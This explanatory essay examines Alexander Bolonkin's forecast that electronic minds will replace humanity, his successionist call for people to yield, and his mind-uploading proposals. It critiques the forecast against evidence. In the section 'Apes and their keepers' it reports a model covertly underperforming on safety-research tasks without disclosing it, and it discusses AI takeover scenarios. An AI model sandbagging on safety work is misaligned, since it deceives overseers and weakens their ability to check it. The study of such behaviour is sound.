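# Alexander Bolonkin's thesis that electronic beings will succeed humanity

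## Alexander Bolonkin and the texts that state the thesis

Alexander Bolonkin (1933–2020) was a Soviet-born aerospace engineer and cyberneticist, a specialist in how machines and other complex systems regulate themselves. From the 1990s until his death, he argued that computers would match the human brain within a few decades, keep improving, and found a civilization that did not need biological people. He thought humanity would end as a species, but individual people could survive and become immortal by moving their minds into electronic bodies.

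Bolonkin's thesis combines two claims. The replacement claim is that electronic minds will displace biological humanity. The transfer claim is that a particular person can become an electronic being and go on living. Either could be true without the other, because machines might displace people long before anyone learns to transfer a mind, or someone might learn to transfer minds in a world where machines never take over. Without the transfer claim, his thesis would be simply a forecast of human extinction.

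Bolonkin coined several terms for his thesis. An E-brain is an electronic brain that equals or exceeds the human one, together with the robots that carry out its commands. An E-being, which he also called an "E-man" or "E-creature", is an electronic person, either a human mind on chips or a mind that was electronic from the start. The E-society is the community of equal electronic minds that he expected to replace humanity.

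Two further terms come from other writers. Mind uploading means reproducing a particular person's mind on a computer. *The Beginning and the End* (2013), a scholarly work on the meaning of life in a cosmological perspective, lists "digital immortality" and "cybernetic immortality" among the other names for this idea. Successionism is the view that it would be good for artificial minds to replace humanity, or at least that nobody should resist it. The term fits Bolonkin, though he did not use it, because he wanted people to leave the scene "with dignity" and put no obstacles in the way of their successors.

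### Engineer, prisoner, émigré

Bolonkin came from Perm, in the Urals. He earned degrees in aviation engineering and mathematics, worked on aircraft at the Antonov design bureau and on rocket engines at Valentin Glushko's, and taught at technical institutes in Moscow. In 1971 he received the higher Soviet doctorate, in cybernetics and mathematics, at the Leningrad Polytechnic.

The KGB arrested Bolonkin on 21 September 1972, when he had written about 40 scientific works. *Bolonkin & Balakirev Trial, November 1973 (30.4)* (1973) describes his trial. It appeared in *A Chronicle of Current Events*, a bulletin that Soviet dissidents typed and passed from hand to hand. The prosecution accused him and the lecturer Valery Balakirev of producing and circulating anti-Soviet literature, some of it printed on a home-made rotary press. The material included the *Chronicle* itself and a translation of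 Robert Conquest's *The Great Terror*. Bolonkin pleaded not guilty and demanded that the court admit the physicist Andrei Sakharov. The court sentenced him to four years in the camps and two in exile, and the authorities tried him twice more in eastern Siberia, in 1978 and 1982.

He regained his freedom during perestroika and emigrated to the United States as a political refugee in 1987. There he worked as a senior researcher at NASA and in US Air Force laboratories, and taught at the New Jersey Institute of Technology. The biography on the Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Memorial Board* page credits him with more than 170 manuscripts and books and 17 patented inventions. The inventions and theories it describes are for spaceflight and aviation: a cable launcher, a hypersonic tube launcher, space towers and an electrostatic sail. Bolonkin put his NASA title under his essay on electronic civilization.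 The title is genuine, but it is mostly a credential in aerospace and offers little evidence of expertise on brains or minds.

### The texts in order

According to Bolonkin's own reference list, the thesis first appeared in 1993, in an electronic book called *Human Immortality and Electronic Civilization*. Later editions are only slightly easier to trace. In the references to an unrelated physics paper, *AB Electronic Tubes and Quasi-Superconductivity at Room Temperature* (2008), Bolonkin listed a 66-page edition from the self-publishing company Lulu, dated 2007, and a third edition from the same company, dated 2006. These dates need some caution. The book's title at least shows that he thought of immortality and electronic civilization as one subject from early on.

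Bolonkin's idea reached a mass audience on 8 September 1998, when the Moscow newspaper *Izvestia* ran an interview with him under the headline "Man is immortal!" The philosopher David Dubrovsky summarized the interview years later in *Кибернетическое бессмертие* ("Cybernetic Immortality"). Bolonkin told the paper that supercomputers would soon exceed the information capacity of the brain, and that people would then become immortal by copying everything in their neurons to a chip. The resulting "electronic man" could take on any bodily shell, would need no air, water or food, would be unharmed by radiation or extreme temperatures, and could travel through space at the speed of light. The interview also added a date, with Bolonkin promising immortality by 2020. Dubrovsky's summary covers only the claim that people could be transferred to chips and does not mention the end of biological humanity.

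Bolonkin's *The twenty-first century* (1999), an essay in the cybernetics journal *Kybernetes*, begins with the end of humanity. It is the main open text of the thesis and combines its two halves. Bolonkin started from a "law of increasing complexity", his claim that self-copying systems give rise to ever more complex ones while external conditions stay constant. He placed computers on the level above humanity and denied that a higher level would ever serve a lower one. He predicted that people would end up on reservations or dead.

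About halfway through the essay, Bolonkin introduced the transfer claim with a thought experiment in which an E-brain offers to record all the information in a dying old dictator's brain. He asked who would refuse, and concluded that dictators would gladly spend their states' resources on such machines, while any democracy that banned the work would fall behind. Bolonkin did not connect the dictator with his own years in the camps in the essay, though a reader might.

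He was much less clear about how many people would become E-beings. Towards the end he expected some hundreds or thousands of leaders, top scientists, specialists and very rich people to do so, while a small remnant of biological humans lived on in zoos and reservations. In the next sentence he expected a human-equivalent chip, body included, to cost $1,000 to $5,000 by 2020–2030, which would bring immortality within reach of most people in industrial countries. Bolonkin did not settle whether transfer would be a privilege for a few thousand people at most or would save most of the rich world's population.

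The essay ends with the words "Revised August 1997", but Bolonkin mentions an IBM supercomputer of October 1998 in it, so he must have revised it again before it was printed. He placed the danger to humanity "approximately 20-30 years from now". Counting from a date between 1997 and 1999, that gives a window of roughly 2017 to 2029, which is still open in December 2026.

Bolonkin published a second essay in *Kybernetes* in 2004, on the beginning of human immortality. It shifted the emphasis from the fate of the species to the prospects of the individual, which are also the focus of most of his later writing on the subject.

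### The Elsevier book

Bolonkin gave the thesis its longest treatment in *Universe, Human Immortality and Future Human Evaluation*. "Evaluation" is the word in the published title. Elsevier published the book in December 2011 in the series Elsevier Insights, and libraries catalogue it under 2012. The first edition is short, with sixteen chapters and three appendices in 156 pages.

The publisher's table of contents opens with two chapters of general science, on stars and planets and then on atoms and nuclei. A chapter on "surprising properties" of the universe follows, and then one each on God, the soul, the self and the emotions. The thesis itself occupies chapters 8 to 15. Chapter 8 has the eight section headings of the 1999 essay, in the same order and the same words, plus a summary. For the other chapters, the headings give this picture:

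| Chapter | Title | Subjects, going by the headings |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | The Advent of the Non-Biological Civilization | The eight parts of the 1999 essay |
| 9 | The Beginning of Human Immortality | Medicine and immortality, "an unexpected breakthrough", intelligence in space; the title echoes the 2004 essay |
| 10 | What are Science, Soul, Paradise, and Artificial Intelligence? | Advantages of E-beings, the human soul, heaven on earth, the Supreme Mind |
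| 11 | Real Breakthrough to Immortality | The obstacle to recording a brain; modeling the soul of a particular person |
| 12 | The Natural Purpose of Humankind Is to Become God | A "law of purpose", electronic civilization as the second step of reason, alien civilizations |
| 13 | Setting God in a Computer-Internet Net | God as a superintellect in the computer network, with its benefits and dangers |
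| 14 | Immortality Becomes a Reality | No sub-headings |
| 15 | Personhood | What makes a human, an AI or an E-being a person |

The book looks more like a collection of separate pieces than a single argument. Chapter 11 starts with a "brief description of previous works by the author", which is normal in a free-standing article but odd two-thirds of the way through a book. Chapters 8 and 11 both have a section called "Electronic Society", and chapters 10 and 11 and the closing summary each have a section on the advantages of electronic existence.

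The new material is mostly religious and philosophical. In the 1999 essay, Bolonkin mentioned God in only a few lines, as the name for the Super Brain, the final mind he expected electronic civilization to produce. In the 2011 book, chapters 4, 12 and 13 are about God. "Soul" had also become a technical term. In the publisher's description it is "only the information in a person's head", and a heading in chapter 11 has "soul" in brackets after "brain information". The chapter on personhood discusses what would entitle an artificial mind to count as someone, a question the 1999 essay had mostly passed over.

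In a heading in chapter 11, Bolonkin called rewriting brain information to chips "impossible to do with current technology" and named this as the main problem with electronic immortality. In 1998 he had expected people to manage it by 2020. The next heading concerns modeling the soul of a "concrete person", and the publisher advertised a new method of getting the main information out of a brain without damaging it. By the time of the book, then, he had scaled back his aim from copying everything in the neurons to capturing what he took to be the main part.

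The first appendix is an open statement about a leap in science and technology in the twenty-first century, addressed to the President of the United States and the presidents and prime ministers of all countries. Bolonkin evidently wanted scholars to read the thesis and governments to act on it.

In 2019 he added an essay on resurrecting the dead, which extended the transfer claim from the living to people who no longer have a brain to record. He had once promised immortality by 2020. When he died on 25 December of that year, at 87, nobody had yet moved a human mind to a chip.

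### Reception

Bolonkin's 1999 essay ran in a section of *Kybernetes* for communications and forum contributions. In a note beneath it, the editor explained that such pieces did not go to referees, so that readers could have them sooner. No expert reviewer had to approve the law of increasing complexity or the price forecasts, so publication in the journal lends the thesis less support than one might expect. The editor also asked for comments and alternative viewpoints. Bolonkin gave only two references, both to 1995 articles in *World Futures*, and left out his Russian sources.

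Scholars have since written very little about Bolonkin's thesis. Reviews of the Elsevier book are hard to find, as are discussions of the essays by people who work on artificial intelligence or the philosophy of mind. Dubrovsky is the clear exception. He listed Bolonkin among the prominent scientists behind cybernetic immortality, along with the cyberneticists Valentin Turchin and Cliff Joslyn and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. A few pages later he used Bolonkin as the example of an oversimplified approach, mainly because, he argued, a recording of someone's information is not yet a conscious person. He still considered the goal itself scientifically respectable and compared it to spaceflight in the days of the rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky.

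Bolonkin found a warmer welcome in a movement. The Russian entrepreneur Dmitry Itskov founded the 2045 Initiative in February 2011 to give people immortality in artificial bodies, and that May it listed Bolonkin among its experts, with a piece called "E-beings: From a Sick Head to an Artificial Body". Its timetable, as The Moscow Times (2013) reported from a conference in New York, had four steps:

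- by 2020, robots that people control remotely with their brains
- by 2025, the transplant of a living brain into a life-support system, which could be a robot body
- by 2035, the move of a mind into a computer
- by 2045, artificial brains with hologram bodies.

The third step matches Bolonkin's transfer claim, but its date is fifteen years later than his. The timetable does not include his claim that electronic beings will replace humanity. Dubrovsky, who wrote in support of the movement and put its following at more than 15,000, even presented cybernetic immortality as a guarantee that Earth's civilization would survive. Bolonkin, by contrast, expected the new civilization to dig up the whole surface of the Earth for minerals.

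Readers outside Russia encountered Bolonkin's name mainly in Dubrovsky's list. In January 2013, the longevity blog Fight Aging! posted *Considering Cybernetic Immortality*, which reproduced part of Dubrovsky's text in English, including Bolonkin's name. The blogger worried that enthusiasm for copying minds would reduce support for anti-aging medicine, and several readers doubted that a copy would preserve the person at all. None of them discussed Bolonkin's version of the idea. Most objections relevant to his thesis likewise come from people who were arguing about mind uploading or machine intelligence in general, rather than responding to him.

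## Why electronic minds would replace humanity, and whether the argument holds

Bolonkin never numbered the steps of his 1999 argument, and he moved between biology, politics and theology without much warning. In its strongest form it runs like this:

1. A system that can copy itself without limit fills all the space open to it, and lasts for as long as the conditions that produced it stay much the same.
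2. Such a system becomes the base for more complex ones, which grow by simplifying or destroying what lies beneath them.
3. Computers are the next level above humanity, and they will not stop improving when they match the human brain.
4. A higher mind never serves a lower one.
5. No state can stop the development of the E-brain, because rivals who carry on will conquer it.
6. If the democracies hold back, some dying dictator will spend his country's resources on the E-brain in return for immortality.

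Bolonkin concluded from this that electronic minds would displace all of humanity except "some tens of hundreds" of people in zoos and reservations. His further demand that people "must leave with dignity" does not follow from any of the six premises.

### The law of increasing complexity

Bolonkin treated the first two premises as a single law of nature, and even as nature's purpose. He gave the law only as a phrase without a verb, "increasing complexity of self-coping systems" under constant outer conditions ("coping" is a misprint for "copying"). His publisher's description of the 2011 book later said that every self-copying system tends to be more complex than the one before it. That is a much bolder claim than the essay's examples require, since they only need something more complex to appear occasionally. The examples are molecules that copied themselves, then micro-organisms, plants,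 animals that ate the plants, predators that ate the animals, and finally people.

The lower levels on this list still exist. In *The Evolution of Life on the Earth* (1994), the paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould called the whole history of life an "age of bacteria". Bacteria live in more kinds of environment than any other group, and one person's gut holds more *E. coli* cells than there have ever been humans. Plants have also survived, and animals would starve without them.

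Bolonkin allowed for some of this. He wrote only that "some" lower levels may disappear, and he thought microbes hold out against us because they adapt and multiply quickly, which people do not. He could add that E-beings would need neither our food nor our air, and so would have no reason to keep the living world going. That reply is fair, but it abandons the pattern he started from, in which each level of life lives off the ones below. If E-beings are dangerous because they need nothing from us, the food chain is not evidence of that danger.

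Biologists have also looked for an upward trend in complexity and found little evidence of one. McShea (1996), in *Metazoan Complexity and Evolution*, defined complexity as the number of different kinds of parts or interactions in a system, or the number of levels at which they nest. He reviewed the evidence for multicellular animals, and the only good evidence of a trend across the whole group was an early rise in the number of cell types. Otherwise he found trends in a few groups and reversals in others. For instance, sponges became more colonial over time and corals less. Discover's *Onward and Upward?* describes a study in which he compared the backbones of ancestral squirrels, ruminants, camels, whales and pangolins with those of descendants some 30 million years younger. He measured how much the vertebrae in each backbone differed from one another and found no trend.

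Even if the most complex forms of life have become more complex, nothing need have pushed them in that direction. Gould argued that life began close to the simplest form that can survive, so random change could lead only towards greater complexity. *Complexity, Natural Selection and the Evolution of Life and Humans* retells his comparison with a drunkard staggering at random beside the wall of a bar, who drifts away from the wall because he cannot go through it. Such drift could produce Bolonkin's more complex systems, but it would not guarantee them or set a timetable for them. Life stayed almost entirely single-celled, for example, for about three billion years.

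McShea also objected that those who rank things from molecules up to people change what they mean by "complexity" from one level to the next. Bolonkin's ranking has this fault, since no single quantity increases across all its levels. He put predators above grazers because predators eat grazers, people above apes because people think abstractly, and computers above people because computers calculate faster and learn by copying.

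Bolonkin's argument has better support now than it had in 1999. *Evolution of Biological Complexity* (2000) argues that evolution has a drive towards complexity, which it equates with the information a genome stores about its environment. In the artificial-life experiments of *Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity* (2011), selection pushed complexity up under some conditions and held it steady under others.

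The proposal closest to Bolonkin's law comes from the mineralogist Robert Hazen and the astrobiologist Michael Wong, whose work Quanta Magazine describes in *Why Everything in the Universe Turns More Complex* (2025). They use a measure called functional information, which is high for a molecule if very few others of the same size could do the same job as well. Their proposed law, as *Biological arrow of time* (2024) quotes it, is that a system's functional information rises if many of its configurations "undergo selection for one or more functions". They apply it to minerals and chemical elements as well as to life. Hazen thinks technology takes the process well beyond Darwinian evolution, because people can reason and experiment in their heads.

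Critics doubt that anyone can test this proposal. The astrobiologist Sara Walker told Quanta Magazine that she could not see what an experiment would look for, and Hazen concedes that nobody can calculate the functional information of even one living cell. The proposal is also not enough to support Bolonkin's thesis, because it does not require higher systems to destroy lower ones. Nor can it be used to predict what comes next. Stuart Kauffman, a complexity theorist who welcomes the proposal, holds that nobody can list in advance the functions that evolution will produce.

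Complexity also has disadvantages. In *Evolution, Complexity, and Life History Theory*, Veit, Gascoigne and Salguero-Gómez (2025) point to species that evolved simpler lives, putting all their effort into a single breeding season where later survival was unlikely. In *Mapping life's disparity and evolutionary constraints in a geometric complexity space*, Dera, Nardin and colleagues (2026) compared 944 living specimens with 15,389 artificial shapes. The living specimens occupied about 0.04% of the range, away from the most complex, uneven forms.

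The replacement claim could still be true without the law, because people could build machines that displace them even if evolution has no direction.

### Computers as the next level

Bolonkin distinguishes living systems from technical ones by their capacity for unlimited self-copying, which computers do not yet have. A program can copy itself in seconds, but it runs on chips from factories that people build and supply. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled every nine months since 2024. This growth comes from manufacturers and their customers, however, and not from machines copying themselves. Bolonkin could reply that his E-brain includes robots, and that a machine cleverer than its makers would soon run the mines and factories itself. Perhaps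 it would, but then self-copying would be a result of the machine's superiority, so the law of self-copying systems could not be the reason to expect that superiority.

His account of the E-society has a different problem. He held that a lone E-brain would have to make others, since a single creature will sooner or later die in an accident and cannot do research as fast as a group. He wrote that it would make them its equals because it "cannot make the upper level". Yet he expected E-brains to keep improving themselves and a higher civilization to grow out of theirs, and so on up to the Super Brain, which might control the laws of nature and outlive the collapse of the universe.

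If higher levels replace lower ones, E-beings will also be replaced, including people who had moved into electronic bodies to escape humanity's fate. Bolonkin did not explain why these people would fare any better than humanity.

### The forecasts in numbers

Bolonkin based his timing on computing power, and his figures do not agree with one another:

| Figure in the 1999 essay | What it implies |
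|---|---|
| Speed and memory double every three to five years | Growth of roughly 1,000 to 100,000 times in 50 years |
| Speed and memory grew a millionfold in 50 years | A doubling every 2.5 years |
| One multiplication a second in 1948, 1 teraflop in December 1996 | A doubling about every 15 months |

Bolonkin equated one human brain with a teraflop, which is a trillion arithmetical operations a second. He predicted that computers would have the brain's capabilities by the end of the twentieth century. By his own measure they already did, since he reported that Intel had built a 1-teraflop supercomputer in 1996. The roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate in *After Life* (1989) was ten times higher. He scaled up from the retina to the whole brain and got 10 trillion instructions a second.

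Bolonkin forecast the price more carefully, predicting that the chip and body would cost $1,000–5,000 by 2020–2030. He put the supercomputers of his day at $55–85 million. Moravec had found that the cost of computing fell 1,000-fold every twenty years. If a teraflop cost $55 million in 1996, at that rate it would fall to $5,000 around 2023 and $1,000 around 2028, both within Bolonkin's decade.

Chips became cheap much sooner. In 2008 AMD launched the Radeon HD 4850, a $199 graphics card for home computers that reached 1 teraflop. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090, which went on sale in January 2025 at a list price of $1,999, reaches about 105 teraflops, or about 1.6 at the higher numerical precision used to rate supercomputers. Bolonkin equates 1 teraflop with a human brain, so by his measure $2,000, excluding the cost of a body, buys the equivalent of between one and a hundred brains.

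The $199 card did not give its buyers a human-level mind, so cheap arithmetic was clearly not enough. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given score on AI tests was falling about 13-fold a year. Moravec's hardware trend works out to about 1.4-fold a year. Better methods must explain much of the difference, and Bolonkin's charts of power and price left them out.

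AI's abilities in late 2026 are also very uneven. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. In November, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI then released its own. Whether VP and VNP differ is a question about the limits of efficient calculation that had been open since the 1970s. In *VP ≠ VNP* (November 2026), Lance Fortnow called the result the year's most important in computational complexity so far.

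Ordinary paid work has proved harder. In *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents real freelance projects, and the best agent's work was at least as good as a professional's on 2.5% of them. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable. The same month, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own research, and none met its standard for employees on any task. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempts.

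Bolonkin expected the E-brain to surpass people "in all fields" within a short time. So far, machines have solved problems that defeated the best mathematicians but still fall short on most freelance jobs. However, their score on freelance work rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in a year, and the period in which he expected the danger to humanity runs to about 2029, so it would be rash to call his forecast a failure.

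### Apes and their keepers

Bolonkin observed that people do not serve apes but experiment on them, put them in zoos and clear their forests. He thought apes obviously could not have kept humans under control, even if they had had the chance, and he saw no reason why E-brains would treat us any differently from the way we treat apes.

The comparison with apes works better for ability than for motive. A more intelligent group can often get its way, but apes did not design humans, choose what humans would want, or test them before release. Humans also serve weaker minds fairly often, as when parents get up at night for infants or people work to feed their pets. Bolonkin considered whether E-beings might keep humans as pets and rejected the idea because E-beings would live in places without air, water or bearable temperatures. Those conditions would make humans inconvenient to keep, but they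 do not show that a higher mind could never want to keep them.

Bolonkin took the E-brain's motive from Darwin. He argued that complex systems strive to reproduce and fill all the space they can, so they compete. Natural selection does produce such creatures, but engineers train AI models by other means, and a model may have no drive to spread. Bolonkin's best reply is that if there are many E-brains and even a few tend to multiply, those few will fill the solar system, whatever the others are like.

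Today's systems give him some support. They prove theorems for users who could not prove them, so being better at a task does not by itself make a system stop serving people. But the evidence that stronger systems can be trusted is weak. In its October 2026 *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, the evaluation group METR assessed Anthropic's claim that there was little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing aims nobody intended. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, and less because of safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Reassurance based on limited capability weakens as models improve, which is when Bolonkin expected the trouble to start.

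*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes a much milder failure than AI enslaving its makers. GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when researchers framed coding tasks as safety research, compared with about 16% when they framed matched tasks as work on making AI more capable. The model did not disclose that it was holding back. This suggests that obedience is something engineers have to achieve and check, and they do not yet know how to do either reliably.

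### Whether anyone could stop it

Bolonkin foresaw calls to destroy computers, to control them strictly, or to build only machines that obey Isaac Asimov's fictional law and put human safety first. He thought all of these measures were hopeless. He argued that a state that gives up a technology falls to one that keeps it, as the peoples of the Americas fell to Europeans with ships and cannon.

Some events of 2026 fit this well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders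 and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw AI far beyond human ability and pause advanced development (Reason, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, November 2026). Congress has not passed it, and an American law would not by itself bind developers in China.

Governments have had more success at slowing AI development abroad. Since 19 November the United States has required licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). The Chinese lab Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to such data centers entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times's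 *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026).

Bolonkin had imagined a leader who could "secretly make the last jump". But the most capable systems turned out to need enormous data centers full of scarce chips. Such buildings are hard to hide, and other states can restrict the supply of chips. He could answer that export controls are themselves a way to compete, and that American companies are still developing AI. That is true, and no government has yet shown that it can stop everyone. But the fact that nobody had stopped AI development as of 2026 doesn't prove that nobody could.

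The dictator has mattered less than Bolonkin expected. Commercial investors have funded the work without being offered eternal life. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026) that Anthropic's share offering that month raised about $81 billion.

Bolonkin's scenario of a dictator using the E-brain to conquer the world also conflicts with his claim that a higher mind never serves a lower one. He partly recognized this, conceding that the E-brain might enslave the victor. He also suggested that E-brains might at first do people favors to calm them and win over their leaders. The race therefore depends on rulers believing that they will stay in charge. If enough of them accepted Bolonkin's view of higher minds, they would have little reason to race and a strong reason to agree on a halt.

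### Nature's purpose and the duty to leave

Bolonkin called trying to slow technical progress "an action against Nature". Even if nature tends towards complexity, it is hard to see how that could oblige anyone to help. Viruses also spread according to natural laws, and nobody thinks a doctor wrongs nature by vaccinating a child. Biologists such as Veit and colleagues do describe an organism's goal as maximizing its fitness, but they mean that past selection favored organisms that behaved this way. A goal in that sense doesn't give any creature a duty to make room for another.

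If anything, Bolonkin's law supports human resistance to being replaced. He derived from it a struggle for existence in which every system strives to reproduce and fill the available space, and he warned that any system that disregards the law is doomed. People who cling to existence are therefore doing what the law describes. His only explanation for why humans alone should stop was that their "historical mission" was over.

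Bolonkin's request that people not obstruct the E-society is also odd, because he claims that nobody can obstruct it. The request matters only if resistance could work, in which case his forecast is wrong. Read charitably, he was advising people as one might advise a dying patient, for whom a struggle would only add suffering. But most dying patients would accept ten more years of life, which a ten-year delay would give to billions of people.

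Bolonkin did offer the consolation that humanity might be the first species in the galaxy to create an electronic civilization, and that the Super Brain would preserve the knowledge of every civilization before it. This comes closer to a reason for yielding, because it suggests that what replaces us could be worth more than we are. But he did not argue for this. He described E-beings as stronger, faster and longer-lived than people, but did not say whether their lives would be good.

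By 2011 Bolonkin seems to have favored a different outcome. The title and headings of chapter 12 of the Elsevier book suggest that humanity would become the higher mind rather than give way to it. This would avoid replacement only if people could move into electronic bodies and still be themselves.

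## How a person would be transferred into an electronic body

Bolonkin thought a person could be transferred into an electronic body because, as he wrote in the 1999 essay, our personality is "only the sum of information contained in our brain". He counted knowledge, memories, life experience and "programs of thinking" as part of that information. If he was right, copying it into a machine would transfer everything essential about the person.

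Bolonkin gave no argument for this premise. He came to it by thinking about artificial hearts and kidneys, reasoning that any sick old person would gladly exchange a failing organ for a better artificial one. But while a heart patient wakes up after the operation and enjoys the new heart, it is much less clear that the patient would wake up after exchanging a brain.

Most of the advantages Bolonkin claimed for E-beings follow from his premise. Chips might last thousands of years, and when one began to fail, its owner could copy its contents to a newer one. A duplicate would be kept in a storehouse, so if an E-being's body were completely destroyed, he could rebuild himself from standard parts and load the copy. Small radioisotope batteries would power the brain for decades or centuries, and nuclear engines would drive the arms and legs. For long journeys, an E-being would travel as a signal,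 and a receiver at the destination would build him a new body.

Some of these claims are overstated. A receiver would have to be sent to another star by slower means before anyone could arrive there at the speed of light. An E-being restored from a backup would lose whatever happened after the last recording. It is also strange for an aerospace engineer to say that radiation would not matter, since radiation corrupts computer memory and spacecraft designers have to shield or harden their chips. None of these problems looks fatal, but they arise only if a person has actually been transferred to the chip.

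### From copying neurons to recording a life

By the time of the Elsevier book, Bolonkin had set aside his 1998 plan to copy everything in the neurons and turned to modeling the soul of a particular person. His 2019 essay on resurrecting the dead proposed a method for this. As Brian Wang summarized it on the technology site NextBigFuture, people would record everything they sense and do, and a computer would infer their motives and the rules they use to make decisions. For people already dead, the computer would produce a rough reconstruction from documents. Bolonkin's references include the nineteenth-century Russian philosopher Nikolai Fedorov. In a passage quoted in IEET's *Technological Resurrection Concepts From Fedorov to Quantum Archeology*, Fedorov expected science to raise the dead by "the gathering of the scattered dust", whereas Bolonkin's method would use only records.

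This differs from the 1998 proposal to copy a person's neurons. Such a copy would include things the person never expressed, whereas a recording captures only what can be observed from outside, and the mind has to be inferred from it. This second approach is called indirect uploading. The transhumanist researcher Alexey Turchin set out a theory of it in *Digital Immortality* (2018), a year before Bolonkin's essay.

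Storing a lifetime of video is the easy part. A camera on someone's glasses, recording at 1 megabit per second for 16 waking hours a day, would produce 7.2 gigabytes a day and about 184 terabytes over 70 years. That would fit on seven 30-terabyte hard drives.

The hard part is reconstructing a mind from the recording. Turchin estimated that a brain's lifetime output through speech, posture and other movements comes to about 2 terabytes. He put the information in the brain itself at around 10,000 terabytes, about 5,000 times as much, allowing roughly 1,000 bits for each of 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. Even with the video added, the record comes to less than a fiftieth of the information in the brain. Turchin concluded that nobody could recover a brain's full wiring from behavior.

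He also argued that a complete copy is unnecessary, since people lose neurons and forget most of what happened yesterday without becoming someone else. He cited estimates that conscious memory holds between 0.1 and 6 gigabytes, and thought that about 10 megabytes of well-chosen facts might capture most of what is distinctive and important about a person. The most useful facts predict what someone will do, distinguish them from others, and matter to them. A preference for Vermeer over Raphael, for example, reveals more than a habit of sleeping eight hours a night, which is predictive but common. On this view, most of what Bolonkin's camera recorded over 70 years would be of little use.

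### Two minds with one record

Turchin compared the task to guessing a mathematical rule from its results. Given 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, the obvious guess is *n*². But the rule *n*² + (*n*−1)(*n*−2)(*n*−3)(*n*−4)(*n*−5) gives the same five numbers, because the added part is zero each time. The sixth number is 36 under the first rule and 156 under the second. More data would rule out the second rule, but other rules would always fit the data too.

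Records of a person's behavior may not reveal the motives behind it. Imagine two cashiers who never steal in forty years, one because she thinks stealing is wrong and the other because she fears the camera above the till. Their records could be identical. Bolonkin's computer would have to infer a motive, and it might build a copy of the frightened cashier that believes stealing is wrong. Nobody would notice the error until the camera broke. An immortal E-being would face many situations that its original never did, so errors like this would have many chances to show.

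A fuller record would help, for instance if the second cashier once told her sister about the camera. But Turchin and Sitelew (2024) point out in *Sideloading* that constant recording misses many of the most important events, because they happened long ago, in private or only in someone's head. Turchin's answer to the problem of rival minds is that people do not fully know themselves either. He cannot say how he would react to winning a million dollars, so several different reactions would still count as his. This answer works for the million dollars but not for the cashier, who knows why she leaves the money alone.

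Reconstructing the dead would be harder because they cannot correct the result. Most of them left little more than a few lines in a register, so a reconstruction would have their name but otherwise be a typical person of the period. In *Classification of Technological Approaches to the Revival of the Dead*, Turchin and Chernyakov list indirect uploading among the methods that current science does not rule out, but they say that none of these methods is possible yet.

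### Dubrovsky's objection

Responding to the 1998 version, Dubrovsky doubted that anyone could copy all the information in a brain, since nobody knew how to do it or even what "all the information" meant in something organized on so many levels. Even if the copying were possible, he argued, it would achieve nothing. He compared a chip holding everything about you to a book holding everything about you. Anyone could make any number of copies or beam it into space at the speed of light, but nobody in it would think, act or be aware of existing. He argued that Bolonkin's electronic man lacks "subjective reality", the conscious experience that always belongs to a particular self, and that without it there is no person and no real thought.

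Dubrovsky nevertheless supported cybernetic immortality. He accepted that the same functions can run on physically different systems, a principle he traced to Alan Turing, and he saw no reason why a mind should need a biological brain. He thought it was necessary to reproduce the way the brain organizes itself, above all a loop that brings together sensation, motivation and memory. Writing no later than January 2013, he hoped for a breakthrough within 10 to 15 years, which means by early 2028 at the latest.

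The comparison with a book is slightly unfair to the 1999 essay. Bolonkin included programs of thinking in the personality, and a running program, unlike a book, can answer questions and revise its conclusions. He did not discuss whether it would also feel anything. The comparison fits his 2019 method much better, because a log of what someone saw and did amounts to a book about them, and any thinking in the resulting E-being would come from the computer that read it.

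Turchin would leave the problem to a future superintelligent AI. He suggests that if only living neurons can have experiences, the AI could put the reconstructed personality into a brain grown from them. That might save the person, but it would undermine Bolonkin's thesis, which was about leaving biology behind.

### The copy and the original

Suppose the electronic man is conscious after all. After technicians record the dying dictator's brain, the E-man wakes up and remembers ordering the procedure, but the dictator is still in bed and will die there. As far as the dictator can tell, he has spent his country's resources on making someone else immortal, and that person now has as good a claim to the presidency as he does.

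Those who hold that identity is a pattern reply that the old man has lost nothing. His body has been replacing its matter for decades, and nobody thinks he died, because the arrangement of that matter lasted, and the E-man has the same arrangement. Turchin proposes that a copy should differ from the original by less than a person changes in one night's sleep, which he puts at roughly 0.1% of personal data. Anyone who rejects this standard, he argues, has to say that a different person gets up every morning. He concedes that reconstructions from records could meet only a looser standard, equivalent to forgetting the past year.

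The argument from sleep is a good answer to the worry that a copy would be slightly inexact. It is a weaker answer to the problem of the man in the bed, because falling asleep and waking up doesn't produce a second person. A consistent pattern theorist has to say that both men continue the dictator's life, and that the death of one is a minor loss if the other survives. Some people can accept that, but the dying man would probably find it hard to.

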